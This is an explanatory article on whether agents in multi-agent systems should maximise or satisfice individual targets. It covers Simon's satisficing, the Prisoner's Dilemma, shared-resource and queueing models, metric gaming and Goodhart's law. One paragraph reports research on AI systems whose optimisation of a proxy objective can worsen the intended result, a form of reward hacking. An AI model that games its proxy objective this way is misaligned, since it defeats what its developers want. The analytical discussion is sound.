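# Satisficing versus maximising individual targets in multi-agent systems

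## What it means to maximise or to satisfice an individual target

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. The agents may be people, firms, software programs or trained models. The system's designer or manager often gives each agent an individual target, which is a level of some metric that the agent should reach or exceed. An agent that maximises picks the option with the highest attainable value of its metric. An agent that satisfices accepts an option that reaches a set level and does not look for a better one. Researchers in economics, psychology, management and computer science have asked which policy gives the better collective outcome, meaning the result for the whole group, measured separately from any member's own metric.

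Members of a group can meet their own targets while the group does badly. Britain's National Health Service required hospital emergency departments to see patients within four hours of arrival. Before the target, about 23% of patients waited longer than that, and within two years the share was 5%, according to Lean Blog's *NHS 4-Hour ER Targets* (2008), which relays BBC reporting. Some hospitals met the target by admitting patients to a ward at three hours and 58 minutes, whether or not they belonged there. Ambulances sometimes waited outside because patients did not count as having arrived until they left the vehicle. Waiting ambulances could not answer other calls, and ambulance services had their own target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes (Bevan and Hamblin, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, 2009). The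 hospitals' figures improved partly at the expense of wards and ambulance crews. Improving a metric without producing the result it was meant to measure is called gaming. This account is second-hand and does not include how often ambulances waited, so it is unclear whether patients fared worse on balance.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the assumption behind such targets as synecdoche, taking a part for the whole. But the four-hour target was itself a good-enough level. A patient seen after three hours and 58 minutes counted as much as one seen after 20 minutes, and nobody had asked the hospitals to make waits as short as possible. The case therefore does not fit a simple account in which too much ambition harms the group.

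### Simon's account of satisficing

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who coined the modern use of "satisfice", started from a similar puzzle. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) recalled a 1934–35 field study in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but quarrelled over how to divide the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. They could not follow the textbook economic rule of shifting funds until the last dollar did equal good in either use, because nobody could measure what a dollar produced in either. One administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, the other as a place where children played under adult guidance, and each judged spending by the subgoal he could see.

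*Administrative Behavior* (1947), which grew out of such observations, described how people do not know all their options, cannot foresee all the consequences and lack a single scale on which to compare them. Simon later admitted that the book treated bounded rationality (choice within limits of knowledge and computation) largely as whatever fell short of omniscience. The book did not yet use the word "satisfice". He developed a positive account in two later papers. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) described the mechanism without naming it, and his 1956 article introduced the name while describing an organism that keeps itself alive with very limited cognitive powers (recounted in the literature survey *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022).

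Let V(s) be the value an agent places on an outcome s. A classical maximiser needs to know V for every outcome, a complete ranking of those values, and the probability with which each action leads to each outcome. Simon allowed V only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, and called the boundary between them the aspiration level. A satisficing agent examines options one after another and takes the first whose outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences, but examining fewer than 100 could be enough for a player looking only for a clearly winning line.

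Simon argued that a person selling a house needs an acceptance price, because offers often arrive in sequence and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. This was his reply to the objection that a seller might find both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory but would surely rather have $25,000. In his view, the seller often never gets to choose between the two.

A seller with enough information can compute the best acceptance price. Suppose each day brings a single offer, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The expected sale price on the third day is $16,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse $14,000 and can accept $16,000 or more. The expected sale price if the house does not sell on the first day is therefore (16,000 + 16,000 + 18,000)/3, or about $16,667, so on the first day the seller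 should accept only $18,000. The appendix to the 1955 paper derives the general rule that today's acceptance price should equal the expected sale price if the house does not sell today and the seller sets every later acceptance price optimally. But that calculation requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers. Simon thought that a seller without this knowledge starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities.

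An agent that uses a threshold may be maximising or satisficing, and to tell which, one has to know how the threshold was chosen. Artinger and colleagues point out that optimal solutions to search problems often take the form of a threshold. In the "secretary problem", for example, one sees candidates in random order and cannot go back to one already passed over. The best chance of getting the top candidate comes from passing over the first 37% and then taking the first who is better than all of them.

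Simon's thresholds also move. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so an agent that starts with an impossible standard eventually finds something acceptable. The agent may instead keep its standard and widen the search; Simon called agents that tend to do this more persistent. In a field example of falling aspirations, virtually all the used-car dealers in a study that Artinger and colleagues review began with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. The intervals were shorter where competition was denser. Simon allowed that, in the long run, choice with adapting aspirations might be equivalent to optimal choice once the resources used in searching are counted. This complicates any comparison of the two policies, because a satisficer whose standard rises after every success may end up pursuing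 its target about as hard as a maximiser.

In the 1955 paper, Simon also considered groups that must make one decision. He proposed listing the members' payoffs separately, V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub> and so on, and accepting an option if each V<sub>i</sub> reaches that person's own level k<sub>i</sub>. Nobody has to weigh one member's gain against another's. However, the group still makes a single choice, whereas in most multi-agent systems many agents choose separately.

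### Three meanings of the word

Later writers have used "satisficing" for things that behave quite differently in a group.

As Simon used the term, satisficing is a rule for stopping a search. The agent takes the first option that reaches its aspiration level, so its choice depends on the order in which it finds the options. Two agents with the same aspiration level can choose differently, and an agent never examines an excellent option that comes after the one it accepts.

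Economists working with known probabilities often drop the search and keep the threshold. They give the agent an objective that is flat above the threshold, so all outcomes that reach it are worth the same. Such an agent can still be a maximiser. Artinger and colleagues cite a 1968 model in which a decision maker minimises the probability of bankruptcy, which amounts to maximising an objective worth 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. If the threshold is 10, this agent prefers a certain 10 to a coin toss between 9 and 30, although the toss is worth 19.5 on average. The agent gains nothing from exceeding 10, but it will put some effort into making sure it gets 10.

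Game theorists say an agent satisfices when it tolerates small forgone gains. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. In an ε-equilibrium, an agent could gain by switching, but no more than a small amount ε. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) instead relaxes the Nash condition by rank, so that each agent i plays one of its top k<sub>i</sub> responses to the others' choices, where k<sub>i</sub> is a whole number. Either rule can be the stricter one. If an agent's three actions have payoffs of 100, 40 and 39, a tolerance of ε = 5 permits only the first, while the rank rule with k<sub>i</sub> = 2 also permits the second. If the payoffs are 100, 99 and 98, the same tolerance permits all three actions, while the rank rule excludes the last.

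For one agent facing a fixed set of options, a tolerance and an aspiration level can coincide. If the best attainable payoff is 100, tolerating a loss of 5 is the same as accepting anything from 95 up. The two differ when the best payoff changes, and in a group it changes whenever the others act differently. If it falls to 20, the agent that tolerates a loss of 5 accepts 15, while the agent with an aspiration level of 95 keeps searching. An agent must also know something about the best payoff to tell whether it is within 5 of it, and Simon's agent lacks that knowledge.

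### A game in which maximisers do badly

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard illustration of how individual maximising can hurt a group. Two agents (here, anyone or anything that makes a choice) each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that agent. Social welfare is the sum of the payoffs.

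| Choices | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for B. Two maximisers therefore both defect and reach a welfare of 2, whereas mutual cooperation would have given 6. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and an agent who departs from it alone drops from 1 to 0. Each agent has done as well as it could on its own metric, given the other's choice.

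Software agents can reach the same outcome without reasoning about the game. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever has brought more reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes game theory as defining the rational outcomes of an interaction, and reinforcement learning as supplying a procedure for reaching one by experience. Agents usually maximise by default, since choosing the best response to the others and greedily improving one's own policy are the same operation. This equivalence needs care when several agents learn together, because a learner can treat the others as part of its environment only while their policies stay fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that learns from the payoff of each round in isolation is still likely to learn to defect, because defection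 brings more reward against any fixed partner.

### How high, and whose result

There are two ways to change the targets in this game, and people often confuse them. One is to change a target's height, which is the level the agent has to reach. The other is to change its referent, which is the agent or group whose result the metric records.

The level of a target affects where satisficing agents stop. If each agent's metric is still its own payoff but it is satisfied with 3, both agents reach their targets at mutual cooperation and neither looks further, even though a lone defector would get 5. Agents satisfied with 1 can also stop at mutual defection, while agents that require 4 cannot stop at mutual cooperation. The highest targets are stretch goals, which look unreachable with present methods.

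Suppose the agents still maximise, but each one's metric is now the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating then yields 6 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the partner defects, so both agents cooperate and welfare is 6. Giving every agent the group total is the crudest fix of this kind. A finer one is the difference reward, which gives an agent the collective outcome minus what that outcome would have been without the agent's contribution.

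Real organisations seldom change one thing at a time. Eddie Lampert, who controlled the American retailer Sears, split it into more than 30 units, measured each unit's profit and loss separately, and expected competition among them to raise profits. Salon's *Ayn Rand killed Sears* (2013) reports that executives whose bonuses depended on their own unit's performance began to undermine other units. *At Sears, Eddie Lampert's Warring Divisions Model Adds to the Troubles* (Kimes, 2013) reports that company sales fell from $49.1 billion to $39.9 billion after the 2005 takeover, but that fall also reflects everything else that happened to the retailer in the period. Even if the reorganisation did the damage, the case does not show whether the units would have behaved better with modest profit targets (a change in height) or with bonuses tied to the company as a whole (a change in referent). The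 following sections therefore treat height and referent separately, and where a study changed both at once, its result cannot be attributed to either alone.

The strong claim for satisficing is that, with the metrics held fixed, a group does better collectively if each member stops at a good-enough level than if every member maximises. The claim is most appealing in places like Milwaukee, where nobody can write down a metric for the whole and each agent has to work to a partial one. An agent that stops early at least has less reason to take from its neighbours.

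The main rival view is that the metric is at fault, and that agents should go on maximising but with a target whose increase is good for the group. Designers can widen the referent, or replace a poor proxy metric (a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants) with a more faithful one. Their tools include mechanism design, the study of how to write payoff rules, and credit assignment, the problem of how to divide a shared result among those who produced it. If the new target is sound, settling for a good-enough level may only make the result worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents who maximise the sum of their payoffs reach 6, while two who would settle for a sum of 5 may stop at an outcome where one gets all 5 and the other gets nothing.

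## Mathematical models of how individual maximising lowers the collective result

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has only two choices. Agents more often choose amounts, such as how many hours to work or how much of a resource to use, and one can then calculate how far maximisers exceed the amount that is best for the group and how much the group loses as a result. Simple models cover harm that agents do to one another, useful work that their metrics omit, and spare capacity that they use up.

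### Spillovers in a shared resource

Suppose four agents share a fishing ground. Agent i uses an amount x<sub>i</sub>, total use is X, and agent i earns x<sub>i</sub>(10 − X). Each unit of use earns 10 − X, so when one agent uses more, every unit earns less, including other agents' units. Economists call this effect of one agent's choice on another's payoff a spillover.

Let Y be the total use of the other three agents. Agent i then earns x<sub>i</sub>(10 − x<sub>i</sub> − Y). The derivative of this payoff with respect to x<sub>i</sub> is 10 − 2x<sub>i</sub> − Y, so the payoff peaks at x<sub>i</sub> = (10 − Y)/2. Since X = x<sub>i</sub> + Y, this means x<sub>i</sub> = 10 − X. All four agents face the same X, so in a Nash equilibrium they all use the same amount x. Solving x = 10 − 4x gives x = 2. Total use is 8, each unit earns 2 and each agent earns 4, so social welfare is 16.

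Social welfare, X(10 − X), peaks at 25 when total use X is 5. If the four agents divide that use equally, each uses 1.25 and earns 6.25, which is more than each earns in the equilibrium.

If the others each use 1.25, a maximiser will raise its own use from 1.25 to 3.125, which gives it the highest payoff. Its payoff rises from 6.25 to about 9.77, each of the others drops to about 3.91, and social welfare falls to about 21.5. The others then have reason to adjust too, and the only point at which no agent gains by changing its own use is where all of them use 2.

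The loss grows with group size. With n agents, the same derivation gives an equilibrium welfare of 100n/(n + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 25 for one user, about 22 for two, 16 for four, 9 for nine and about 1 for 99. A lone user bears all the harm from its own overuse and stops at 5, whereas one user among 99 bears very little of the harm it causes.

*Worst-case Equilibria* raised the question of how much performance the internet loses because its users and service providers act selfishly, with no authority to steer them towards a social optimum such as minimum total delay. Computer scientists already measured what an algorithm loses through missing information or limited computing power, and the paper proposed treating missing coordination the same way. Researchers now call the comparison between the worst equilibrium and the optimum the price of anarchy. In the fishing example, maximisers obtain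 64% of the attainable welfare.

### Useful work that the metric leaves out

Agents can also lower the collective outcome by leaving something useful undone. Suppose two workers have 10 hours each. Worker i spends m<sub>i</sub> hours on their own work and the rest helping worker j. Worker i's output is m<sub>i</sub>(1 + 0.2h<sub>j</sub>), where h<sub>j</sub> is the hours worker j spends helping. Helping takes time from the helper's own work and adds nothing to their own output, so if each worker's target is to produce as much as possible, neither helps and the team produces 20.

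Suppose both agree to spend m hours on their own work and 10 − m hours helping. Each produces m(1 + 0.2(10 − m)), or 3m − 0.2m<sup>2</sup>, which peaks at m = 7.5. Each then gives 2.5 hours of help and produces 11.25, so the team produces 22.5. Either worker could raise their own output to 15 by no longer helping, which would reduce the colleague's to 7.5. If both stop helping, each produces 10 again.

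An equal split is not the best that the team can do.

| Worker A's hours (own work / help) | Worker B's hours (own work / help) | A's output | B's output | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.5 / 2.5 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team produces most when one worker does nothing but help. A manager who looked only at individual output would rank that worker last.

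*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the general argument. In its model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. A higher α increases effort on the measured tasks but may draw attention away from the unmeasured ones.

Their main illustration is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Suppose the scores measure basic skills without error and nothing measures higher-order thinking. The best rate of pay for scores is then

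α = B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub>(C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub>).

B<sub>1</sub> is the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills, and B<sub>2</sub> is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. The ratio C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub>, which comes from the teacher's costs of effort, is the amount of untested teaching the teacher drops for each extra unit of tested teaching. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit and each extra unit of tested teaching displaces 0.6 units of untested teaching, the best rate is 0.4. If untested teaching is worth 2 per unit, the best rate is −0.2, so the employer would do better to penalise high scores than to reward them. The ratio can also be negative, because practice in basic skills may make higher-order thinking easier to teach. The employer should then pay more for scores than basic skills alone would justify.

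Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a builder renovating a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. Among contracts of this form, the best is a flat fee. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all effort into finishing on time. Under a flat fee, the builder gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to divide the time as the client asks. The proof assumes that the builder does not mind working up to a certain number of hours. If every hour were a burden, a flat fee would buy no work.

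Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to people who divide their time between individual projects and teamwork. They call it "dangerous" to reward the individual projects when an employer cannot easily assess each person's contribution to the team. The flat fee removes the reward for raising the metric, so it falls outside the distinction between how high a target is set and what it refers to. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives in the first job cannot draw attention away from the second. The arrangement that yields 30 in the two-worker example looks similar, but its gain comes from the formula for output, not from measurement.

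They cite evidence about the contracts that firms choose. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent representatives, in districts where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show that firms with weaker incentives performed better.

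### Spare capacity and local optima

Jobs take longer when a worker has less spare capacity, though that capacity can look like waste to anyone responsible for a single machine or department. In a standard queueing model, a clerk can finish one job an hour on average. Jobs arrive at random, at an average of λ per hour, and the time each one needs also varies at random. The mean time from a job's arrival to its completion is then 1/(1 − λ) hours, where λ is also the clerk's utilisation (the share of time spent busy). This is 5 hours at 80% utilisation, 20 hours at 95% and 100 hours at 99%. Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% gets about 19% more work done, but the average job takes four times as long.

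Jobs are delayed because they arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time. The clerk cannot save idle time for a rush, and with little idle time a backlog takes so long to clear that the next rush often arrives first. If jobs arrived exactly an hour apart and each took slightly less than an hour, no job would wait, even though the clerk would be busy almost all the time.

Whether the group loses depends on how much harm delay does. Suppose a finished job adds 10 units of value and each hour that a job spends waiting or in progress takes away 1. At utilisation λ, the net value per hour is 10λ − λ/(1 − λ). It is 4 at 80% utilisation and −9.5 at 95%, and it peaks at about 4.7 when the clerk is busy 68% of the time. The manager could measure utilisation exactly and still miss this loss, because the harm from delay falls on people outside the office.

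Management writers made the general point without algebra. Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, wrote that even if every part of an imperfectly organised system does as well as it can by its own objectives, "the total system will often not perform as well as possible" by the system's objectives. He limited the claim to imperfectly organised systems and did not say that it always holds. In The Systems Thinker's *A Lifetime of Systems Thinking*, he added that improving a part can harm the whole, and gave the example of a Rolls-Royce engine that stops a Hyundai from running. That example concerns the fit between parts, a problem that could arise even if nobody had an individual target.

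*The Goal*, by Goldratt and Cox, gives a version closer to the clerk's case. In this novel about a struggling factory, a consultant named Jonah explains the book's central idea to the managers: "A system of local optimums is not an optimum system at all." He asks them to imagine a machine X that must run all 600 hours available in a month to meet demand, and a faster machine Y that supplies X with parts and needs to run only 450. If the managers keep Y busy for all 600 hours, it makes a third more parts than X can process. The factory ships nothing extra, and the surplus piles up in front of X.

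One of the managers suggests settling for 90% utilisation instead of 100%. Jonah asks why 90% is acceptable and not 60% or 25%, and says that such numbers are meaningless unless they are based on the constraints of the system. The right level for machine Y is 75%, because it would still produce a surplus at 90% and would leave X short of parts at 60%. A lower target helps only if somebody has worked out how low it should be.

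Another episode in the novel shows how a local improvement can use up capacity elsewhere. Years earlier, the factory had sped up some machining by cutting off three millimetres of metal at a time instead of one. The thicker cuts made the metal brittle, so the parts needed heat treatment, and the furnaces became one of the factory's two bottlenecks. The machines had time to spare, and going back to thinner cuts would remove about 20% of the furnaces' load.

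The story is invented, so it illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often real factories behave this way. Trietsch (2004), in *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, argues that Goldratt's wider "theory of constraints" is neither a theory nor a correct methodology, but grants that it often leads to major successes. The arithmetic of X and Y does not depend on that theory, but it leaves out the randomness that causes the clerk's delays. With random variation, even a machine that stays within its capacity can build up a long queue.

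### Goodhart's law

In the fishing example, each agent's metric is exactly its own payoff, and social welfare is the sum of the four payoffs, so better measurement would not recover any of the 9 units the group loses. A poor proxy metric causes a different problem, which can arise even when an agent works alone.

Suppose a worker has 10 hours. An hour of real work adds 1 to the result that the manager wants and 1 to the metric. An hour of gaming adds 2 to the metric and nothing to the result. As long as nobody rewards the metric, the worker has no reason to game it, and the metric matches the result perfectly. When the manager asks for the highest possible metric, the worker spends all 10 hours gaming, which gives a metric of 20 and a result of zero. Past data would show only the perfect match, so the manager could not have used it to predict this outcome.

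This problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. As he recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant the remark as a humorous aside and based it on limited observations.

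Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data arose, so the collapse does not imply that the original relationship was a coincidence. In Britain, for example, Goodhart helped estimate a stable relationship between broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing bank deposits) and the rest of the economy. It failed within a few years, and he attributed much of the failure to a reform that led banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. The relationship for a narrower measure of money held up over the same period.

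The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the law in 1997 in its most quoted form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a universal rule. If an hour of gaming added only 0.5 to the metric in the example above, a maximising worker would do only real work, and the metric would stay accurate under any amount of pressure. A proxy fails when agents can raise it with less effort than it takes to produce the result. Ackoff's example is a firm that pays commission on the size of a sale rather than its profit, which encourages salespeople to sell underpriced goods. Goodhart noticed that those who set a target may also be at fault, since they want to report success and may tolerate manipulation that helps them do so.

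In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply Goodhart's law to the training of general-purpose AI systems, where developers optimise a formal objective that only approximates what they want. They argue that beyond some point, further optimisation can make the intended result worse without bound while the proxy keeps improving. Because nobody can locate that point in advance, they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. This conclusion assumes that the gap between the proxy and the intended result is of a harmful kind, which they consider the plausible default but have not measured. If they are right, not knowing where that point lies also makes the limit hard to set, and a developer could stop too late to avoid the harm or so early that real improvements are lost.

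In the case of the teacher, test scores may accurately measure basic skills, and the teacher may raise them honestly, but pupils still lose whatever the tests leave out. This problem differs from both spillovers and gaming. A single target can cause several of these problems at once. For example, the four-hour limit in British emergency departments led to both gaming and a spillover onto the ambulance service.

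### When maximising does no harm

If agents do not affect one another and each one's metric records what the group values, maximising is the best policy, because the sum of the payoffs is greatest when each payoff is greatest. The four fishers can create this situation by dividing the fishing ground into private quarters. Suppose that each fisher's use then reduces only that fisher's own return, but four times as fast, because it is concentrated in a quarter of the space. Each earns x(10 − 4x), which peaks at x = 1.25 with a payoff of 6.25, so maximisers reach the full group total of 25. If fish swim between the quarters, each fisher's use would again reduce the others' returns.

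Interdependence can also be harmless. Suppose it costs a country 3 to control its pollution, and each country that pollutes costs every other country 1. Polluting is always cheaper for the country that does it. With three countries, universal pollution costs each of them 2, which is less than the 3 they would pay to control it, so the selfish choice is also best for the group. With ten countries, universal pollution costs each of them 9, so they would all be better off if they all controlled it. Predicting whether maximising will hurt the group therefore requires comparing an agent's gain with the total loss to all the others.

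Making the collective outcome every agent's metric also removes the conflict. In this common-payoff game, nobody can gain at the group's expense, and the best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium. The agents may still fail to reach the best plan, because there may be several equally good ones. In the two-worker example, suppose that both workers now maximise the team's output. The team makes 30 if one produces and the other helps, 20 if both produce, and nothing if both help. A worker who thinks the colleague equally likely to do either expects a team output of 25 from producing and 15 from helping. Both therefore produce, and the team makes 20, the same as under selfish maximising.

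The two workers can also get stuck on an inferior plan. If both spend 7.5 hours on their own work, the team makes 22.5, and neither can change that total alone. A manager who can see both workers would tell one of them to help. Garrido-Merchán likewise argues that a planner who controls all the agents in a software system can treat a common-payoff game as a single decision problem. Agents that learn separately cannot, because they can know the best attainable value without knowing which of several optimal plans the others will follow.

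Shared payoffs also require somebody who can set every agent's metric. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI deployments in which one organisation governs all the agents from those in which several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In the second kind, no organisation can change the whole system by itself, and Reid and colleagues expect new failures from misaligned incentives. A company could give all its own agents the same payoff, but it would need its partners' consent to do the same for theirs. Even within one company, a single agent's actions may barely affect a large group's total, a problem that difference rewards address.

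### What the models leave open

These models prove that individual maximising can lower the collective outcome, and they identify the quantities that determine the loss. Whether a real group suffers that loss depends on the size of those quantities, which has to be measured in the group itself. In the two-worker example, help is worth giving only if each hour of it raises the colleague's hourly output by more than 0.1. If the figure is 0.05 instead of 0.2, one producer and one helper make only 15, while two workers who maximise their own output make 20, the best possible total.

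The models also describe agents who care only about their own metric and calculate their best choice without error. Such agents would stay at a Nash equilibrium, but they may never reach it. Suppose the four fishers start at the optimum of 1.25 each, and in every round they all choose the best reply to the others' previous choices. Their use jumps to 3.125 each, drops to about 0.3, rises to about 4.5 and soon alternates between 0 and 5. When everybody uses 5, total use is 20 and each agent loses 50, compared with a payoff of 4 at equilibrium. If they adjust one at a time instead, they settle at the equilibrium of 2 each. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that theorems rule out guaranteed convergence to a Nash equilibrium for agents who learn without knowing one another's payoffs.

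A loss from maximising does not show that satisficing would do better. The fishing example compares maximisers with an ideal plan worth 25. The agents could carry out that plan only if somebody knew the right total and everybody kept to their share. Agents who stop at a good-enough payoff might do better or worse than the maximisers' 16, depending on the level they set.

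## Mathematical models of good-enough targets

### A payoff target for each fisher

Suppose each of the four fishers now has a payoff target and uses the fishing ground only as much as it must to earn that amount. If all four use x, each earns x(10 − 4x). With a target of 5, each fisher uses about 0.69, the smallest solution of x(10 − 4x) = 5. Social welfare is then 20, compared with 16 when the fishers maximise.

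| Payoff target | Use per agent | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 24 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 7 | 2 | 16 |
| None (maximising) | 2 | 16 |

Any common target above 4 and up to 6.25 beats maximising, and any target below 4 does worse, because the agents stop while the ground could still support much more fishing. Four agents cannot all earn 7, since the best equal division gives them 6.25 each. In the table, an agent that cannot reach its target is assumed to earn as much as it can. Such an agent behaves like a maximiser, so a target of 7 brings the group back to the Nash equilibrium.

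The outcome also depends on where the agents start. Suppose all four are already using 2 when a manager gives them a target of 5. With the others at 2, no agent can earn more than 4, so none can reach the target alone and none cuts back. A target of 3 would work better at first. Each agent can earn 3 by using only 1, and as the others cut back too, each needs still less, until they settle at about 0.35. Welfare falls to 12, but the manager can now raise the target to 5, and the agents will settle at 0.69. Agents that lower their own aspiration levels after failing might start cutting back without a manager.

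The best target, 6.25, leaves no room for error. If one agent briefly uses 1.5 instead of 1.25, each of the others needs about 1.34 to keep earning 6.25, and this raises the amount everyone else needs. If they adjust one at a time, their use climbs until nobody can reach the target, and they end up using 2 each. A target of 6 lowers the group's total welfare by one unit, but the agents return to using 1 each after any error that leaves everybody below 1.5.

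These results also depend on the rule that agents use as little as they can. If all four use the same amount, each earns at least 5 as long as that amount is between 0.69 and 1.81. A target of 5 is therefore compatible with any welfare from 20 to 25, and the agents end up at 20 because they prefer low use.

### A maximiser among satisficers

If three agents keep using 0.69 while the fourth maximises, the maximiser uses about 3.96 and earns about 15.7, and the payoffs of the other three fall from 5 to about 2.7 each. Social welfare, the sum of the payoffs, rises from 20 to about 23.9 because the target of 5 had left much of the resource unused. The sum alone does not show that three of the four agents lost almost half their income.

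The maximiser keeps this advantage only if the others do not respond. If they fish more to get back to 5, they cannot all succeed while the fourth agent maximises. The only point at which nobody wants to change is the old equilibrium, where all four use 2 and earn 4, which is less than the maximiser earned as a satisficer. A maximiser can more easily exploit agents with lower standards for a long time. Three agents who want only 4 each can still earn it by using 1.33 each, while the maximiser uses 3 and earns 9.

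A designer who controls all four agents can rule out such a maximiser. If the agents have different owners, each owner can gain by replacing a satisficer with a maximiser, at least until the others react.

### Ignoring small gains

The fisher who abandoned its target stood to gain more than 10, but cooperation is easier to sustain when agents can gain only a little by breaking it. Roy Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) studies cartels using the ε-equilibrium, in which agents forgo gains of up to ε. Its firms choose their outputs repeatedly over a finite number of periods, and the price falls as total output rises, so they face much the same problem as the fishers. If the firms are willing to forgo small gains, and the industry lasts long relative to the number of firms, there are equilibria in which a cartel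 survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the length of a game matters. Suppose two agents play it for 100 rounds with the same payoffs as before. Both follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until one of them defects and then defecting for good. Each earns 300. An agent that defects in the last round earns 302, because its partner has no time to retaliate. An agent that defects in round 99 gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in the next, and one that defects earlier loses overall. The most an agent can gain is therefore 2 in total, or 0.02 a round.

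In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, exact maximisers would defect in the last round to gain 2 points. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate and each earns only 100 points. Agents who ignore gains as small as 2 points over the whole game, or 0.02 a round, can cooperate throughout.

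Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, question the moment at which Radner's definition measures the gain. An agent that has reached round 100 faces a choice between 3 and 5, and the difference no longer looks small. They study players who discount the future, so a gain in a distant round counts for little at the start of the game but for its full value once the round arrives. If each player must instead be within ε of its best payoff from the current round onwards, any ε below 1 leaves constant defection as the only equilibrium. (In their version of the game, defecting always brings 1 more in the current round.)

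They also describe a single-player game in which the player can continue without loss or end the game and lose 1. A plan to end the game far enough in the future is within ε of the best plan when judged from the start, although ending the game never benefits the player.

Radner also considered agents who judge a gain when they can take it but average it over the remaining rounds, as Mailath and colleagues note. Such agents can cooperate for a long time and defect near the end. In the 100-round game, agents with a tolerance of 0.1 can cooperate for the first 81 rounds, because in round 81 a gain of 2 averages 0.1 over the 20 rounds left, including that one. With a tolerance of 0.02, they can cooperate only in the first round. The case for ignoring small gains therefore depends heavily on how agents assess them, and a designer of software agents would have to make the agents assess gains from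 the start of the game and keep to that assessment.

Tolerance does not guarantee cooperation under any of these definitions. Every Nash equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, so two tolerant agents may still defect from the first round. In Radner's application, who belongs to the group is also unclear. A cartel raises its members' profits by charging customers more, so the collective outcome may get worse if buyers are included.

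### Settling for a second-best action

In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, each agent i chooses one of its top k<sub>i</sub> actions, though it may not know how much it gives up by not choosing the best one. If every k<sub>i</sub> is 1, the result is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no agent randomises.

One game in the paper is a small version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 2 to 11. If they ask for the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who asked for less receives the lower amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower amount minus $2. The best reply to a request for $11 is $10, which pays $12. Each player has a reason to keep undercutting the other until both ask for $2, the only pure Nash equilibrium. If both players accept a second-best action, both asking for $11 is also an equilibrium, and social welfare can be $22 instead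 of $4. In experiments with this game, people tend to ask for large amounts.

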